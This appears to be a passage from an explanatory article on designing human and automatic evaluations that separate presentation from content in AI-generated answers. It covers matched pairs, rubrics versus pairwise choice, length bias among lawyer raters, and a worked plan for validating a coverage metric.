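Liking a text can also have practical value, because people may stop reading one they dislike. Despite their results, Balepur and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't ignore what users prefer. In most of these experiments, people had a reason to keep reading because they received money or course credit, or took part as professionals. But a car buyer who dislikes a dense answer can close the page, and then its ten facts are of no use. A comprehension test that requires everyone to finish the text wouldn't measure this benefit.

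If the version of the used-car answer with headings wins 75 of 100 votes, buyers who read it may take in eight of the ten facts, while those who read the dense version take in six. Or both groups may take in six, and the headings only make the answer look more thorough. An overall preference can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't record what readers learned or did with the text.

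## Evaluation designs that separate presentation from content

To find out why the used-car answer with headings wins 75 of 100 votes, researchers have to change the texts, the question they ask raters, or the way they analyze the results.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, the rater sees two versions of one answer side by side, unlabeled and in random order, and chooses one. Both versions contain the same facts, so if raters consistently prefer one, the preference must come from whatever the researcher changed. Raters also need a "no difference" option, because a rater who finds the two equal but has to choose may pick the one on the left.

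Most of the work is in writing the versions and checking that their content is the same. Collecting votes adds to the work, since detecting a small preference takes many votes, and a researcher who wants to test headings, length and tone needs a separate set of pairs for each.

Even a well-made pair can mislead if raters judge it in unrealistic conditions. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, studied spoken descriptions of lecture slides for blind and low-vision students. They built 250 pairs, each differing in only one of six respects, such as length or terminology, and asked four blind or low-vision people to judge them. In the length pairs, the raters usually preferred the longer description, although the study's accessibility rules call for descriptions that fit into the lecturer's short pauses. But the raters heard each description on its own, so they never experienced the main disadvantage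 of a longer one, which is missing part of the lecture.

### One format for every text

Researchers can also convert all the texts to a single format, such as plain paragraphs with one citation style, and then ask raters which text they prefer. A program can easily do this conversion for thousands of texts. The votes then no longer reflect differences in headings, bold or lists, but length, sentence difficulty and tone can still influence them.

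Conversion can also damage some texts more than others. A table comparing four charging plugs becomes much less useful as a paragraph, while an answer already written in paragraphs loses nothing. Hwang and colleagues suspected that their conversion had hurt one system in this way. A common format also hides any benefit of good layout, so developers who want to know which answers will serve readers best should test them as readers will see them.

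### A separate question for each quality

Researchers can ask raters about coverage and readability separately instead of changing the texts. *HIGHRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) does this for news summaries. Several people first highlight the important parts of an article, each with a word limit equal to the expected length of a summary. Raters then see a summary next to the article, which is shaded darker where more people highlighted it. They score the summary from 1 to 100 on whether it contains all the important information, and again on whether it contains only important information. Raters judge clarity and fluency on separate screens that show only the summary.

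A summary that reads well but omits a heavily highlighted fact can therefore score high on fluency and low on coverage. Highlighting an article takes extra work, but researchers can reuse the highlights for any number of summaries. Hardy and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other more when they had the highlights than when they had only the plain article.

Even when raters score readability and content in separate questions, the halo effect can still raise every score. In RoSE, even ratings of content rose with summary length. Highlights make omissions easier to spot, but a score from 1 to 100 still records the rater's impression and doesn't show which facts the rater found.

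When judgments of presentation and content separate, researchers can check each metric against human judgments of the quality it is meant to measure. *RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries this with programs that write the "related work" section of a scientific paper. Its metrics cover different qualities, including the choice of citations, the order of the content and the quality of the writing. Six graduate students compared pairs of sections on several of these qualities.

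Xie and colleagues report that each metric agreed best with judgments of the quality it was designed for. For example, an LLM judge of writing quality matched 11 of the 17 clear majority preferences about writing, including all five with a strong consensus. But guessing would match eight or nine of the 17 on average, so the overall result could easily be luck. The published table also compares each metric only with judgments of its intended quality, so readers can't check whether the LLM judge agreed less well with judgments of other qualities.

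The benchmark's results for different systems are stronger evidence for separate scores. When GPT-5.5 wrote without a list of papers to cite, its writing scored 0.72, compared with 0.525 for the human authors, but it got zero for recovering the authors' citations. The zero was inevitable because the scoring program could only match citations to a supplied list. But across all 52 combinations of model and method, the correlation between writing quality and citation recovery was 0.02, so a single overall score would hide which of the two a system was good at.

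### Listing or checking facts before choosing

Having raters list what a good answer needs before they read any also makes omissions more noticeable. The researcher records both the list and the final choice, and can see when a rater prefers an answer that lacks something they listed. Raters can also check answers against a list that specialists have prepared, which helps when they don't know the subject.

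In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the first approach for long research reports. Their 16 raters, all with at least a master's degree, noted what the request called for, read two reports in full, and compared them on four qualities, including completeness and coherence. They then chose one and gave a short reason.

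The instructions also told raters to penalize padding and to credit headings and bold text only if they made the report more coherent or helped it meet the request. Raters were to check whether citations were relevant and supported the claims, instead of counting them.

This level of care takes a lot of time. Lv and colleagues encouraged raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flagged any pair that took less than three minutes. At the encouraged pace, three raters judging all 5,651 pairs would need a combined total of roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours.

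It is less clear whether the warnings worked. Any two raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but a shared preference for headings would also produce agreement. A proper test would randomly assign raters to judge the same matched pairs with or without the warnings. If the warnings work, the warned raters should choose padded answers less often. The test should also include pairs in which the longer answer contains more of the needed facts, because warned raters might reject longer answers even when the extra length is useful.

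The warnings are a sensible precaution, but they may not eliminate the influence of presentation. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look up facts, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors in confident text.

Listing facts first may also change people's preferences, as may have happened in Batch 2 at TREC. The votes would then reflect what people choose after careful preparation, and ordinary readers might choose differently.

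### Rubrics and the case for preference

With a rubric, the rater scores one text on each criterion in a list. The simplest rubric is a fact list, with one criterion per fact. Specialists usually have to write a new rubric for each task, but the scores show where a text gained or lost points.

A rubric separates content from presentation only if researchers report scores for the two kinds of criteria separately. Lv and colleagues used their preference data to train a model that writes rubrics. Its rubric for a report on network failures gives "Clear Structure" the same weight as coverage of the common failures, so the total score combines presentation and content. They also rewarded the model when its rubrics picked the reports that raters had preferred, so it could learn to write rubrics that favor any presentation raters liked.

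Preferences can also do better than rubrics. The main evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as reviewing a contract or drafting questions for a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. For each answer, its instructions set six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness, to the same level. All the answers followed the same formatting rules.

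For each task, a lawyer either compared all three answers in pairs or scored each one with a rubric written by legal experts. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. Yang and colleagues then checked how well the 1,530 pairwise choices and 1,539 rubric scores recovered the intended order.

| | Choosing between pairs | Scoring with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
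| Share of comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Choosing between pairs of answers recovered their order better than scoring them did on both measures, and the differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Eight LLM judges also recovered the order better by comparing answers than by scoring them.

The gap in rank correlation is much wider because that measure pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task before ranking the three levels. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If each choice independently has a 67% chance of favoring the higher level, the majority will favor it about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore turned moderately reliable individual choices into a ranking that nearly always matched the intended order. It helped the rubric scores much less because they were so close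 to an even split.

Most individual criteria did not distinguish the levels. Two answers from different levels received the same number of points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the model's instructions, most often completeness. The rubrics may therefore have missed differences in depth or nuance. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers can recognize such qualities without being able to list them in advance, and that people find it easier to compare two texts than to score one.

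But the equal scores may also have been correct. If an intermediate answer already contained the points that a task required, a rubric focused on completeness should score it about the same as an excellent answer. The intended order comes from the instructions to the model, and there is limited evidence that it reflects real quality. One experienced lawyer reviewed the method, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighboring levels about two-thirds of the time. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience favored the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years favored it in 74.3%. With so few senior lawyers, the difference could be due to individual taste, but it is some reason to doubt that the longer and more elaborate answers were always better.

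### When the better answer is also longer

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was longer. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A program that always picked the longer answer would therefore recover the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To test the role of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude wrote new versions of the weaker ones that reversed the difference in length, at least approximately. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,200, the target for the new version was 2,800.

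The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7% overall, from 74.4% to 42.8% against intermediate answers, and from 64.2% to 45.0% against good ones.

To estimate how much of the original lead came from length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then

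before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length, or something that comes with it, accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point lead. At equal length, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time. The share of the lead unrelated to length could be anywhere from 6% to 56%.

The experiment shows that these lawyers' choices depended heavily on which answer was longer, or on something that changed with length. Longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to meet a word target can change its quality in other ways. Without a count of the needed points in each version, the experiment can't show whether the lawyers were wrong to choose as they did.

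In the original comparisons, a larger difference in length didn't clearly strengthen the preference. The higher level won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have noticed which answer was longer without paying much attention to how much longer it was. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise choices may also have been faster partly because of shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

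The length reversal included only pairwise choices, so it doesn't show how rubric scores would have changed. If rubric scores had stayed slightly higher for the excellent answers, they would have matched the intended order better than the choices did in the reversed pairs. A fairer comparison of the two methods would use answers of equal length at each level.

### What written criteria leave out

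Even a good rubric may miss part of what people value. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated the size of that part from real-world choices, such as upvotes, prizes and the acceptance of scientific papers. Their data cover 2.8 million texts in seven fields. They compared how well three models predict which texts people chose. The first uses only checks that a program can run, the second adds written criteria that a language model applies, and the third also learns directly from the texts and the choices.

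Suppose the model trained on the texts ranks a chosen text above an unchosen one 75% of the time, and the model with written criteria does so 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the criteria capture 15 of the 25 percentage points of predictable preference, or 60%. By this measure, written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though less on some individual tasks. In humor, fiction and academic peer review, they captured 61% to 85%.

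Two people then reviewed the texts that the criteria underrated and found that common features were clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. Annotators could recognize these features but often found them hard to describe precisely. A fact list gives no credit for clear writing, and a rubric that includes "clear writing" may still fail to capture what readers respond to.

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share but can't put into words. Neither adding more criteria nor using better judges closed the gap. They also removed many irrelevant cues, but the model trained on the texts could still be using some they missed. Upvotes for a story may also depend more on unstated taste than a choice between two answers about car batteries does. The study is good evidence that written criteria can't fully replace preference,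 particularly where style is part of the purpose, but its percentages may not apply to factual questions.

### Raw and adjusted results side by side

Arenas can leave the voting unchanged and publish each system's rank with and without style control, which takes almost no extra work once they have stored the answers and votes. But the gap between the two ranks still reflects both padding and useful content, and a developer can advertise whichever rank is more flattering.

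A coverage score for the same answers would make the two ranks easier to interpret. If a system falls 20 places after the adjustment but has high coverage, its longer answers probably contained useful facts. If its coverage is low, padding or attractive formatting is a more likely explanation.

### Validating a coverage metric from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a metric that scores coverage from 0 to 1 and wants to use it on answers to consumer questions. The developer would test whether the score rises with the share of needed facts in an answer and stays the same when only the presentation changes.

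The developer starts with 100 questions. For each one, three specialists independently list the facts that a good answer needs, and the developer keeps those that at least two listed. Suppose this leaves ten facts per question. The metric can generate its own lists, but the test uses the specialists' lists, so the metric loses credit for leaving out important facts.

Writers then produce four versions of each answer:

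- **A:** all ten facts, in plain paragraphs
- **B:** the same text, with headings
- **C:** plain paragraphs with two facts removed, and the remaining facts explained at greater length
- **D:** the same text as C, with headings

C must be as long as A, or a metric that only counted words would pass the test. The writers remove facts at random, so they omit both major and minor ones.

| Pair | What differs | Expected result |
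|---|---|---|
| A and C | C lacks two facts | A scores about 0.20 higher |
| A and B | B has headings | Equal scores |
| A and D | D lacks two facts but has headings | A scores about 0.20 higher |

Two human raters compare each answer with the specialists' list and mark whether it contains each fact. They don't choose between the versions. Their marks confirm that A and B contain all ten facts and that C and D contain eight. If a fact meant to be left out still appears in different wording, the writers fix the answer. At five minutes per check, the 800 checks would take about 67 hours.

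The developer should decide in advance which results would count against the metric. One reasonable standard is that A must score higher than C in at least 90 of the 100 pairs, and higher than D in at least 90. The average difference between A and B must also be no more than 0.03, about a third of one fact.

Suppose A beats C in 94 pairs but beats D in only 82, and headings raise the score by an average of 0.08. The metric can detect missing facts, but it gives headings almost as much weight as a fact. It fails the test, although a developer who tested only for omissions would have approved it. The developer should repeat the test with other changes to presentation, such as padding, longer sentences and a more confident tone.

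Planted omissions are probably easier to detect than real ones, because the writers remove a fact completely, whereas a real answer may partly explain it. Psychias and Gao call their accuracy figures an upper bound, because the defects they planted followed the same categories as their metric. The plan therefore needs a final stage with ordinary answers from several systems. Raters count the listed facts in each answer, and the developer compares those counts with the metric's scores for individual answers and for systems. Low agreement would be evidence against the metric even if it had passed every test with planted omissions.

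A low correlation with overall preference would not count against a claim that a metric detects rule violations, because that claim is not about which answer people like. In the audio description pairs, an LLM judge that applied the accessibility rules decided 72% of the controlled pairs, and in 88.3% of those it picked the description that followed the rules. But its length scores matched only 16.5% of the raters' choices in the length pairs. The first result supports using the judge to find rule violations, while the second is a reason not to use it to predict which description a listener will choose.

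### Validating a metric that predicts what users choose

Some developers want to predict user choice, such as which of two chatbots people will keep using. Overall preference is the right standard for this purpose. The developers should show ordinary users answers to the users' own questions, with the original length and formatting, and ask which they prefer. If users prefer answers with headings, the metric should favor those answers too.

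This metric should predict votes better than simple baselines such as word count, and it should work on systems and questions that the developer didn't use to build it. Matched pairs can still show whether it exaggerates a preference. If users choose the version with headings 55% of the time and the metric scores that version higher 95% of the time, the metric will mislead a developer who is deciding how much formatting to use.

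Disagreement among users limits how accurate any metric can be, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which individual raters agree. The best rubric-writing model that Lv and colleagues trained matched the majority of three raters on 65.7% of new pairs. They treat the 71.4% agreement between individual raters as a practical upper bound. That is correct if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, because no metric can beat chance on the evenly split pairs. But if about 83% of raters would favor the more popular report in every pair, individual raters would still agree about 71% of the time, while a perfect metric would match the majority of three about 92% of the time. The model may therefore have much more room to improve than the 5.7 points between 65.7% and 71.4%.

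A developer can also use an imperfect metric to reduce the number of votes needed. The method in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* combines the metric's scores on many texts with human judgments on a smaller random sample. Suppose the metric scores chatbot A higher in 60% of 10,000 unjudged pairs. In 500 other pairs that users judged, the metric scores A higher in 62% and users choose A in 55%. The metric overstates A's support by 7 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%.

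When the unjudged set is much larger than the human-judged sample, the share of human judgments saved is about the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. Even a negative correlation can help, because the developer can use the human judgments to determine which way to correct the scores. The result is an unbiased estimate of what users prefer, including any preference for headings.
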